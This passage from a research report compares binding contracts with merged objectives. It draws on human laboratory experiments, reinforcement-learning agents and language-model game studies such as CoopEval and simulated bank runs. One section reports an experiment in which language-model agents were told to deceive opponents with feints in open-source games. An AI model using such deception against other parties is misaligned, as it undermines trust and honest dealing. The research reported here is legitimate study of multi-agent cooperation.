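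Some of the gaps can close, but only if unexpected options turn up. Suppose the mule passes up a large bale, reaches the water, and finds a small bale beside it. Petersen's rule now requires it to drink, because the small bale is worse than the large one it gave up. The mule therefore behaves as if it preferred water to a small bale, although it had no such preference before. It could still choose either way between a large bale and water. Petersen proved that if the options fall into separate groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to nothing outside it, then at least one option from each group always remains open to free choice.

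These proofs cover only options the agent didn't foresee, and only when chance plays no part. For an agent that knows its options, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument like the one about the mule, and says readers should judge it accordingly.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps close immediately instead of gradually. Critch and Russell's result about policies gives this objection some support. If the agent can choose at random among plans, every plan that no other plan beats maximizes some weighted sum of the agent's rankings. An observer who saw only the agent carrying out such a plan could always describe it with a fixed set of weights.

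Petersen replied that the weights wouldn't predict what the agent does next, because it might choose differently if given the same choice again. An indifferent agent might also do that, but only until one option improved slightly. If extra cheese were added to the pepperoni, an agent that had been indifferent between pepperoni and anchovy would choose the pepperoni, while an agent that can't compare the two might still choose the anchovy. This answers Wentworth for new decisions, but an agent that makes one plan for everything it will ever face has no new decisions in which the difference could appear.

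Petersen's theorems describe a single agent with incomplete preferences. In the same discussion, he distinguished this agent from a group of subagents that each have complete preferences. He thought collusion among the subagents would be the main obstacle to building such an agent out of a group.

John and David show why the difference matters. A single agent that follows Caprice can accept the anchovy because it knows it can go on to pepperoni. John can't rely on this, because once they have the anchovy, David would rather keep it, and Caprice allows the pair to stop there. John would then have 1, when he could have kept mushroom and had 2, so he should refuse the first swap unless David is bound to accept the second. The pair can therefore reach pepperoni only by signing something like the contract Wentworth and Lorell describe, and David must not be able to get out of it once he has his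 anchovy.

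## Laboratory experiments with people

In laboratory experiments, some people cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without any agreement, and many defect even when they could easily have made a binding one. The standard theory predicts that selfish players always defect without a binding agreement and cooperate under a suitable one.

### Promises to pay

In *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Andreoni and Varian (1999) let each player make a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. In their game, A gets 6 and B gets 7 if both cooperate, and they get 3 and 4 if both defect. A gets 9 for defecting alone, B gets 11, and the other player gets nothing in either case. A therefore gains 3 by defecting and B gains 4, whatever the other player does. If A promises B 5 for cooperating and B promises A 4, each does better by cooperating and neither has to trust the other.

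*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) reports that cooperation rose from 26% to 50% when players could make these offers. Andreoni and Varian found this encouraging, but they also saw some evidence that players had tastes for cooperation and equity, which the theory leaves out.

Charness and colleagues then ran a larger test with harder games. They recruited 144 students in California, mostly graduate students or people with very high grades, and had them play 25 rounds for money. In every round, each student played with a partner chosen at random from a group of four. The test used three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, each with two sessions that allowed payments and one that did not.

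| Game | Total if both defect | Total if both cooperate | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 92 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 44 | 84 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Payments at least tripled cooperation in every game. They worked worst in game 3, where the players had the least to gain from cooperating, though three games are too few to establish a pattern.

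Cooperation still fell well short of 100%. In about a third of cases, at least one promise was too small, so the player receiving it would have gained by defecting even against a partner who was certain to cooperate. Even when both promises were in the range that the theory recommends, both players cooperated 54% of the time in game 1, 60% in game 2 and only 29% in game 3.

Game 1 shows what went wrong. Without payments, A gets 40 and B gets 52 if both cooperate, and they get 28 and 24 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 52 if it is A or 60 if it is B, and the other player gets 8. A gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator, so B has to promise A at least 12 for cooperating. B gains 8 in the same way, so A has to promise B at least 8. But these promises don't protect a player whose partner defects. If B defects, A gets 8 + 12 = 20 by cooperating and 28 by defecting.

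Larger promises give more protection. The table shows how confident A must be that B will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. The figures for B are the same.

| A promises B | B promises A | Payoffs if both cooperate | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 44, 48 | Complete, and then cooperating only breaks even |
| 10 | 14 | 44, 48 | Above 75% |
| 12 | 16 | 44, 48 | Above 50% |
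| 14 | 18 | 44, 48 | Above 25% |
| 16 | 20 | 44, 48 | Any chance at all |

Raising both promises by the same amount costs the players nothing if both cooperate, because the increases cancel. According to the theory, every pair of promises in the table can lead to cooperation, but in the experiment the size of the promises mattered a great deal. Charness and colleagues estimate that adding 5 to the sum of the two promises made mutual cooperation about 13 percentage points more likely. If either promise was the bare minimum, mutual cooperation was 32 percentage points less likely.

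One interpretation is that a bare-minimum promise is like an insulting offer in a bargaining experiment, which people reject to punish whoever made it. Anger may have played a part, but caution would be enough to explain the result, because a player promised only the minimum gains nothing by cooperating and loses if the partner defects.

In game 1, leaving out bare-minimum promises, players cooperated most often when their promises were identical. Both cooperated 94% of the time in these cases, although there were only 17 of them. Both cooperated 65% of the time when the payments narrowed the gap between their payoffs, and 60% when the payments widened it. A narrower gap made people more likely to cooperate only if they were the ones who gained from it, so they don't seem to have been giving up money for equality. Equal promises may instead be easier for both sides to recognize as a deal.

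Talking alone might not have helped much. In game 1, after promises of 12 and 16, each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever they intend to do themselves. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* recounts Robert Aumann's argument that in games like this, a listener who hears "I will cooperate" learns only that the speaker wants them to cooperate. A binding promise to pay changes the listener's incentives even if the listener believes nothing the speaker says.

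### When the contract goes away

A contract can also affect what people learn about each other. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) tested this with a trust game, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*. The first player can keep $8 or pass it to the second player, which triples it to $24. The second player can then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. On average, the first player gains by passing the money only if the second player is more than 50% likely to split it.

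Everyone played four rounds. In one condition, the first player heard that the second had chosen a binding contract for the first two rounds, and then that the second had rejected it. The other condition never had a contract. All the first players passed the money when there was a contract, but only about 40% did in the later rounds without it. In the condition that never had a contract, about 86% passed the money at the start, and that share did not fall in the third round.

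The earlier comparison of contracts and merged objectives assumed that players who lose their contract return to their earlier behavior. In this experiment, people who lost their contract trusted less than people who had never had one. If trust stayed at the same levels in the fourth round, people in the contract condition passed the money 70% of the time overall, and the others 86%.

Malhotra and Murnighan argue that people credited the contract for their partner's good behavior, so they learned nothing from two successful rounds about whether the partner was trustworthy. That is plausible, but another, simpler explanation is that someone who has been using a contract and suddenly refuses it may be planning to keep the $20. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by ending the contract with a public coin toss, since people could infer nothing about their partner's intentions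 from the result.

Malhotra and Murnighan suggested non-binding contracts as a remedy, because people who keep them show that they can be trusted. Several experiments suggest that such agreements influence behavior. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* lists four, including Malhotra and Murnighan's, in which people often made an informal agreement and kept it even when breaking it would have earned them more.

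*Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006) studied one-off deals in which one side moved first. It found more trade when contracts bound nobody than when they bound some of the players. Traditional theory predicts the opposite, with no trade when nobody is bound and full trade when some players are. One possible reason for the reversal is that when only some people are bound, an honest-looking offer might come from either a bound or an unbound partner. The result is evidence against partial enforcement more than against enforcement in general.

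### Control and disappointment

People may also resent being bound. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which a principal, playing the role of an employer, could require an agent to do a minimum amount of work. The agent then chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who did less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

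The overall effect on the principal was mixed, because a minimum also forces the least willing agents to do something. Suppose that, without a minimum, eight agents in ten would do 20 units of work and the other two would do none, for an average of 16. If the principal imposes a minimum of 5 and the eight willing agents take offense and do only 10, the average falls to 9. A minimum of 20 would raise the average to 20, however offended they were. A weak requirement can therefore be worse for the principal than a strict one or none.

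This experiment gives all the control to one side, whereas parties to a treaty or a supply contract usually bind each other. Kessler and Leider studied mutual restrictions in four games where both players act. They compared an unenforced "handshake" agreement with a contract that combined the handshake with an enforceable minimum. If being bound caused enough resentment, the handshake alone should have done better. It did strictly better in only one game, in which two sellers compete on price. Kessler and Leider suggest that control may not undermine goodwill when the restrictions apply equally to both sides.

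They also suggest that one reason people leave contracts incomplete is that the unenforceable parts can establish a norm for how the parties should behave, which influences them where a court could not. This influence would be valuable in the earlier hold-up example, where the supplier can't prove how carefully it adapted its factory.

But flexibility can also create grievances. Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder (2011) had buyers choose between a contract with a fixed price and one with a range of prices. If the seller's costs turned out high, the fixed price could make trade impossible, while the flexible contract let the buyer choose a price that covered the costs. The seller then chose to deliver normal or poor quality. Poor quality cost the seller slightly more, so a seller who cared only about money would never have chosen it.

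Sellers chose poor quality more often under flexible contracts. Suppose a fixed contract sets the price at 40, and a flexible one allows anything from 40 to 140. A seller with the fixed contract expects 40 and gets it. A seller with the flexible contract may hope for 90 and feel cheated by a buyer who pays 50, even though that is more than the fixed price. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder conclude that people use a contract as a reference point for judging whether they have been treated fairly.

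Incomplete contracts therefore create a problem besides hold-up, since leaving the price open causes trouble in this experiment even though the seller has nothing to invest. The parties have to choose between a rigid contract that sometimes prevents a worthwhile trade and a flexible one that gives them grounds for resentment.

### Giving people a common aim

Experimenters can't give a person a new utility function, so they put people in a team, give them a joint task, or make part of their pay depend on how the team does.

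Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman (2005) tested how strong a team identity has to be before people stop free-riding, or benefiting from other people's contributions without contributing themselves. They used a public goods game like the earlier three-player example, except that each person chooses how much to contribute, not just whether to.

Eckel and Grossman varied how they created the teams. Identifying people as members of a team was not enough to overcome self-interest, but contributions were higher when the members had first solved a problem together. The reason is unclear. Working together might make people care about the team, or it might just convince them that their teammates are likely to contribute.

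Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini (2007) also found that a group label alone did not affect behavior. Behavior changed when they made group membership matter more by having a player's group watch the decisions, giving its members a common stake in the payoffs, or both.

One of the games was the battle of the sexes, which resembles the earlier game of insisting and yielding. Players became more aggressive when their own group was watching and less aggressive when the other group was. This helps them coordinate when only one group is watching, because the player from that group insists and the other yields. If both groups were watching, both players might insist and get nothing.

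A common aim within a group can therefore make its members harder to bargain with. In Dai's terms, two merged blocs might be further from agreement than their members were before merging. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because people with an audience have a reason to show loyalty whether or not they feel it. A common stake is also ambiguous evidence of merged goals, because it gives even a selfish player a reason to favor the group.

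### Testing team reasoning

It is even harder to tell how people reason once they share an aim. Hi-Lo is little help, because people choose High whether they reason as a team or just assume that the other player chooses at random.

Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2010) looked for cases where the explanations predict different choices. They gave people sets of options and asked some to pick any option they liked, some to guess what another person had picked, and some to try to match a partner's choice without communicating.

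Suppose two people are trying to choose the same option from boiled cabbage and three popular flavors of ice cream. If they coordinate by predicting each other's favorites, they should choose the most popular flavor. If they reason as a team, they should look for a rule that leads both of them to the same option. "Choose the odd one out" is such a rule, so they should choose the cabbage, even though hardly anybody would pick it as a favorite or guess that someone else had.

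Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported the rival explanation, in which people start from what others are naturally inclined to pick. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context. So a shared aim doesn't guarantee that two people will reason as a team, even when they know they will both be paid for matching and have no conflict of interest.

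### Comparing agreements with shared aims

None of these experiments gave some players an enforceable agreement and others a shared payoff or identity in the same game. Payments raised cooperation by 32 to 51 percentage points in the three games of Charness and colleagues, but this can't be compared with the effect of solving a puzzle together in a public goods game, because the number of players and the temptation to free-ride were different.

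A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the report, a contract with a payment of 1.5 and an equal split of the total give each player the same payoffs. An experimenter could give one group the contract and another the split, and have a third group play the original game after working together on a puzzle. Any difference in behavior between the first two groups would have to come from how people understood the arrangement, because the money would be identical. The experimenter could then end all three arrangements at random and see who kept cooperating.

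It would also help to let some people choose after seeing what their partner had done. A player who wanted the largest total would cooperate even if their partner had just defected, because that raises the total from 2 to 3. A player who cooperated only because they expected a teammate to do the same would defect. Without a test like this, higher cooperation in a team shows that identity changed what people did, but not necessarily what they wanted.

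The experiments on agreements have a different limitation, because the experimenter enforces every contract perfectly. Nobody disputes whether a player cooperated, and the computer transfers the money. If a court collected only three payments out of four, a promise of 16 in game 1 would be worth 12 to A on average. A would then only break even by cooperating, even if B were certain to cooperate. The laboratory results therefore show how well people design and respond to agreements that somebody else reliably enforces.

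The stakes are also small. Participants in the experiment by Charness and colleagues earned about $15 for an hour, including $5 for turning up, so each round was worth around 40 cents. People might keep an informal promise when breaking it would gain them so little, but break it if their business depended on the outcome. Larger stakes could also make people more careful about what they promise, so it isn't clear in which direction the results would change.

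Laboratory conditions are equally favorable to shared aims. The experimenter decides who is on the team and how to divide its earnings, and usually tells everyone the payoffs. Participants therefore don't have to bargain over how much weight each person's goals receive, and they can't gain by exaggerating how much they value an outcome. Agents merging their objectives outside the laboratory would have to resolve these problems before they had a common aim to act on.

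## Experiments with learning programs and language models

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The programmer chooses the reward and can base it on how well the agent's team does, whereas a person put in a team may not want what is best for it. Programmers can therefore train some agents under a contract and others on a common goal, and compare how they play the same game.

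Before 2025, most agents in such experiments were small programs that had to learn each game from scratch. Since then, researchers have increasingly used language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and play it immediately.

### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, trained agents to play a game called Cleanup. The agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and cleaning earns nothing. Each agent earns more by eating while others clean, so selfish agents neglect the river and the apples run out.

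Before the game starts, one agent can propose an amount that the others will pay to whoever removes a piece of waste. Any agent can veto the proposal. If none does, the game makes the payments automatically and agents can't opt out of them, though they can still choose not to clean.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, with this procedure, selfish agents reach the largest possible total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats, provided they can observe everything in the game and write sufficiently detailed contracts. This is because the proposer can claim the whole gain from the contract, and so has an incentive to make that gain as large as possible.

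In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, A could propose a penalty of 1.5 for defecting and a fee of 1 that B pays on signing. Both then cooperate. A gets 3 and B gets 1, which is what B would get by refusing. So the theorem guarantees the largest total but not a fair division of it. It also requires that only one agent make proposals. If two can, one may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting the other's, and the total can fall short of the maximum.

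Learning to use contracts is harder, because an agent that hasn't yet learned to clean earns little under a contract that pays for cleaning, so it may reject a contract that would be valuable later. The researchers therefore trained the agents in two stages. For the first nine-tenths of training, they imposed contracts at random, so that the agents learned how to play under each one and what it was worth to them. They then froze the agents' play and let them learn which contracts to propose and accept.

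The experiments compared contracting agents with purely selfish agents, agents that could give each other rewards at any time, and a single controller with a merged objective, which chose everyone's actions to maximize total reward. In Cleanup, the contracting agents earned more in total than the selfish or reward-giving agents, and at least as much as the controller. Two-stage training mattered most in groups of four or eight agents, where contracts did less well under ordinary training.

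The controller could do anything that the contracting agents did, so if it earned less, it must have been harder to train. If each agent has five possible moves, a controller of eight agents chooses among 390,625 combinations at every step, while each contracting agent chooses among five. The result is evidence about learning and doesn't show that the merged objective was a worse goal. In a simpler game, where the best plan is for everyone to invest everything, the controller did better than two-stage contracting in the larger groups.

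Another game shows why the contracts need payments. An ambulance is stuck behind slower cars as they approach a merge. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while a car loses only 1. Letting the ambulance past would make the total score much higher, but the cars would lose points, so they won't agree to it without payment. When the ambulance could offer them a subsidy for staying behind it, the total rose well above what selfish training achieved.

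The researchers decided what each of these contracts would pay for, and the agents chose only one number, such as the price of removing a piece of waste. As in the laboratory experiments with people, there were no disputes to settle, because the game could detect every relevant action.

### Shared rewards and lazy agents

The simplest way to merge learning agents' objectives is to give each agent the group's total reward. This removes any conflict of interest, but the shared reward doesn't separate out what each agent's own action contributed.

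Suppose seven agents share a reward for picking apples and one stops. The reward hardly changes because the other six are still picking, so the agent that stopped may learn that picking apples is pointless. Researchers call this a lazy agent. An agent may also learn not to clean the river if it starts cleaning just as a teammate stops picking and the reward falls. Programmers call the general problem credit assignment. A selfish agent has less trouble with it because its reward depends mostly on its own actions.

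Agents can also share only part of their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied contracts under which each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They defined a game's self-interest level as the largest *s* at which cooperating is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3*s* by defecting. If B defects, A gets 3(1 − *s*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases, A does better by cooperating when *s* is less than 2/3 and is indifferent when *s* is exactly 2/3, so the self-interest level is 2/3.

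A player who keeps two-thirds of its own reward and receives one-third of the other's has the same incentives as a partly merged player who values the other's payoff at half of its own:

| Outcome | A's own payoff | After each gives away a third | A's payoff plus half of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only A defects | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Only B defects | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

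The figures in the last column are 1.5 times those in the column before, so the contract and the partial merger rank the outcomes identically. This is the same threshold of one-half that appeared in the opening section. A learning agent responds only to its reward, so apart from the scale of the numbers, the training is the same whether a programmer describes that reward as the result of a contract between selfish agents or as the goal of agents that care about each other.

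The self-interest level usually falls as a group grows. Suppose each cooperator still gives up 1 and creates 2 for the rest of the group. With ten agents, each can keep only 2/11 of its reward. Each agent still values every other agent's reward at half of its own, but it now has nine others to consider. If the ten stand in a ring and each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbor, each can keep two-thirds by sharing only with the neighbor whose choice affects it. This holds however large the ring is.

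#### How much sharing is enough

In longer games, nobody can calculate the self-interest level directly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents to be selfish, then gradually increased how much the agents shared until the group did as well as it could. Starting from selfish habits makes the test harder because the agents have to unlearn them.

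The researchers used two games with seven agents each. One is a version of the river-cleaning game. The other is Commons Harvest, in which apples grow back faster when more remain in the same patch, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. When they trained selfish agents in Commons Harvest, groups of up to four managed the patches well, but larger groups emptied them.

The table gives the average total reward over five training runs. The second column translates each contract into partial merging.

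| Share of own reward kept | Weight on each other agent's reward | Commons Harvest | River cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level at 0.29 to 0.33 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in the river game, so agents had to give each of the others a weight of about 0.4 and 0.5, respectively. The differences further down the table could be due to chance.

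Sharing also changed how the agents divided the work. In a recording of the river game, three selfish agents clean at the start, leave as soon as apples appear, and return only when the apples have run out. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleans full time. It never picks an apple, but it gets part of the reward for every apple the others pick.

The researchers then trained new agents that had never played with others. In both games, the agents did best when they kept the share at the self-interest level, and slightly less well when they split the total equally. A likely reason is that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent learn what its actions achieve, although the experiment didn't test this separately. If this explanation is right, designers who want the largest total may do better by merging the agents' goals only partly.

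Fully merging the agents' objectives didn't make them coordinate well. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a shared reward earned less in total than one agent playing alone. They would all have gained if six of them had stood in a corner, but they never learned to do that.

Poor results can also make a game look like a social dilemma when it isn't one. In a third game, agents choose between red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, and green ones, which reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms later benefits when others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent should therefore choose green. Agents trained in the ordinary way ate red almost exclusively, so sharing rewards seemed an obvious remedy. But the agents had missed the benefit of eating green because it came so long after the action, and they learned it only when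 training started with one player and added the others gradually.

### Six language models and four dilemmas

Language models make it possible to compare many kinds of agreement, because the same model can play under all of them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

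- The prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the opening section.
- A public goods game with three players. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none does, while a lone free-rider gets 2.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. If they cooperate, each gets 10. If the investor's partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.
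- The traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives it plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. Undercutting the other by a dollar always pays, which leads both players down to $2.

Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models defected nearly every time, whereas some people in laboratory experiments cooperate anyway. Models that reason step by step cooperated no more or less often than those that don't. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

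The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see how a new partner had behaved. One version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.

The third kind was a mediator, a third party that follows a public rule and chooses for any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The flexible lawyers described earlier work in the same way. The fourth was a contract under which players pay each other depending on what they do.

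Each model proposed its own mediator or contract, all the players voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes was adopted. Players could still choose not to delegate to the mediator or not to sign the contract.

Tewolde and colleagues put the results on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The first column of results gives every model equal weight. The second shows the results after a simulation in which the better-performing models became more common in the population.

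| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation with fairly simple strategies, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, so the models had to both recognize that cooperating could serve their own interests and find the better equilibrium.

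They were worst at using reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They did worse when they were given more history and when further rounds were more likely, although the prospect of future rounds should encourage a selfish player to protect its reputation. When GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning, it found uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions under reputation. A bad record can be hard to interpret, because a player may have defected to punish somebody else.

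#### What selection changed

The simulation started with equal numbers of each model and ran for 1,000 steps. At each step, models that earned more than average became more common and those that earned less became rarer. No model learned anything or changed how it played, so the averages changed because the mix of models did.

With no mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, whose cooperation the other models had been exploiting, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection removed the models that used the mechanism badly, and almost all the remaining models cooperated. Competitive pressure strengthened these mechanisms, which is encouraging for designers. But the figures close to 1 describe the populations that survive, and a designer who has to deal with every model in use today should expect figures nearer to those in the first column.

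A model's success can depend heavily on its rivals. When all the models were equally common, Qwen3-30B did second best in the public goods game with contracts. By the end of the simulation, it was second worst because the population it had done well against was gone.

The averages also don't show how the models divided the gains. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other models paid it. Claude averaged only 0.56. It was sometimes too generous toward models that occasionally defected, and it did better once selection had made those models rare. Both had access to the same contracts, so an agreement that raises the total can still leave one party with much less than another.

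#### Where weaker models struggled

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with mediators, compared with 0.86 for Claude. GPT-4o sometimes correctly identified delegating as its best choice, then chose at random, with the stated aim of staying unpredictable. Contracts were easier for the models at this stage, because the best action was fairly obvious once they had signed a good contract. This is why contracts did better than mediators at first, but no better after selection.

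Designing a contract was more difficult. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperation a player's best choice whatever the others did. In the trust game, every model except Claude succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. The investor's partner in that game gains 10 by keeping everything, so a penalty smaller than 10 still leaves the partner better off keeping everything. The vote made up for many bad proposals, since the players needed only one good contract between them.

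Contracts caused the most confusion in a fifth game, the stag hunt, which the researchers included as a check. Two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does badly. Neither has reason to cheat if the other can be relied on, so they need reassurance more than different incentives. Every mechanism except contracts solved this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models, especially in games more complex than these.

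### Telling models to maximize the total

Every model in *CoopEval* was told to maximize its own points, so the results compare ways to make selfish agents cooperate and don't test merged objectives. Tewolde and colleagues chose selfish instructions deliberately. Users and developers can make models more cooperative through instructions or further training, but they may not want to if their model then loses to others.

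Researchers could use the same games to test a common goal by telling the models to maximize everyone's combined points. Maximizing the total should be easy in the prisoner's dilemma, as explained in the opening section. In the trust game, if the investor invests, the total is 20 whether the partner shares or keeps everything. Two models with this goal would agree that the investor should invest, but they would need a fairness rule or a contract to choose 10 each over 0 for the investor and 20 for the partner.

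Such a test would also have to check whether the models had really adopted the goal. An instruction in a prompt is weaker than the reward that shapes a reinforcement-learning agent, and a model might follow it in an easy game but not when the stakes seemed different. In a mixed population, models that sincerely maximized the total payoff could also lose out by cooperating, as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had no common goal, but it likewise had no protection when it cooperated, and its average payoff without a mechanism was −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected.

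### Strategies that other players can read

The theory of program equilibrium assumes that players can understand each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated.

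The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time. Removing the names of the strategies made little difference, and replacing every name in the code with a random string lowered its score only to 84%, so it was mostly following the logic and not just recognizing famous strategies. Weaker models improved a great deal when they reasoned step by step, with one going from 40% to 80%. All the models had more trouble with programs that make some of their choices at random, which matters because the simulation-based programs described earlier rely on random choices.

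Unlike the exact-copy program, a language model can recognize different versions of the same strategy, but it will sometimes be wrong. An error rate of 12% would still be serious for an agreement that depended on a single reading.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The model could rewrite its program ten times, after reading its opponent's previous version. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The agents told to avoid deception still pursued their own payoffs, so the instructions restricted their methods but didn't give them a shared goal.

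The instructions affected the programs. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints. Agents that had to avoid deception copied their opponents more and put most effort into defenses. But the deceptive agents didn't earn substantially more than their opponents in either the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. The honest agents seem to have defended themselves reasonably well because they could read and rewrite code, at least when the same model wrote both programs. A more capable model might be able to hide a trick that a weaker one couldn't find.

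Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote strategies in plain language instead of code. In each round, one player, the dictator, sees the other player's strategy and then either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided which choice the dictator's strategy required.

The winning strategy, out of nine, was to share with anyone who would share in return. When two players both use it, each one's choice depends on the other's, as with two FairBots. FairBot needs a theorem to resolve this circularity, but Claude judged that both players would share. Every other strategy also shared with the winner, except the one that always takes.

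The strategy that always takes came last, just below the one that always shares. Three of the conditional strategies took from the unconditional sharer, one of them because its author had told it to punish players whose generosity supports exploiters. These rankings depend on which strategies Glass included and on how he valued money. Each extra unit was worth less than the one before, so receiving from one player made up for sharing with about five others. Conditional cooperation would be riskier if sharing cost more.

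### Commitments in simulated financial crises

In a bank run, unlike in most of the games so far, one player's choice alters the game for the next, because each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave. In a September 2026 preprint, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren simulated this with seven language models. In each of twelve rounds, fifteen depositors, all controlled by copies of one model, decided how likely they were to withdraw. The bank would survive if enough of them stayed.

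A second simulation involved a borrower whose loans came due before its investments paid off, so its survival depended on lenders agreeing to wait. In a third, a project could start only if fourteen of fifteen backers pledged their money at once. These situations are closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma, because agents who can count on the others have little reason to leave.

The researchers compared a version with no agreements or communication with three kinds of voluntary commitment:

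- The bank, borrower or founder offered to pay agents who promised to stay. Agents who accepted couldn't leave early.
- The bank, borrower or founder asked for unpaid promises. Agents could withdraw from these after one round's notice.
- The depositors, lenders or backers formed their own coalition, which members could leave with notice.

The simulation enforced every commitment while it lasted. The table shows how often the bank survived, the borrower paid everyone, or the project started, out of 35 attempts at each.

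| Arrangement | Bank run | Loans | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid commitments | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalition | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Every kind of commitment helped on average, but binding agents more tightly and paying them did not produce the best results in the bank or loan simulations. One reason is that a promise to pay depositors adds to what the bank owes. Too many promises can bring the bank closer to failure, so the models running the banks made few offers. On average, paid commitments covered 8.9 of the 15 units deposited, compared with 11.9 for coalitions. In *CoopEval*, payments moved points between players, so this problem couldn't arise.

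Timing also seems to have mattered. When agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of attempts succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. In the loan simulation without agreements, 26 of the 29 failures happened before the borrower's first investments paid off. Fu and colleagues conclude that early commitments reassure the agents who haven't committed, and one model did cite the amount already committed when it decided to stay. But models that were more willing to commit early may also have been less inclined to panic, so the figures alone don't prove that early commitment caused the success.

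The comparison doesn't isolate enforcement either. The arrangements differed in who proposed them, whether they paid, how easily agents could leave, and what agents could learn about each other. The version without agreements allowed no communication, so some of the improvement may have come from agents sharing information. Testing a version where agents could announce their intentions without binding themselves would help separate the effect of information from that of enforcement.

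The choice of model often mattered as much as the arrangement. Without any agreement, DeepSeek depositors kept the bank from failing in all five attempts, while Claude depositors failed in all five. With a coalition, Claude depositors succeeded every time, but depositors using one of the two GPT models still failed every time. Each simulation used copies of a single model, so the results don't show whether a few agents prone to withdrawing could start a run among agents that use a different model and are less prone to it.

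## Evidence from firms and households

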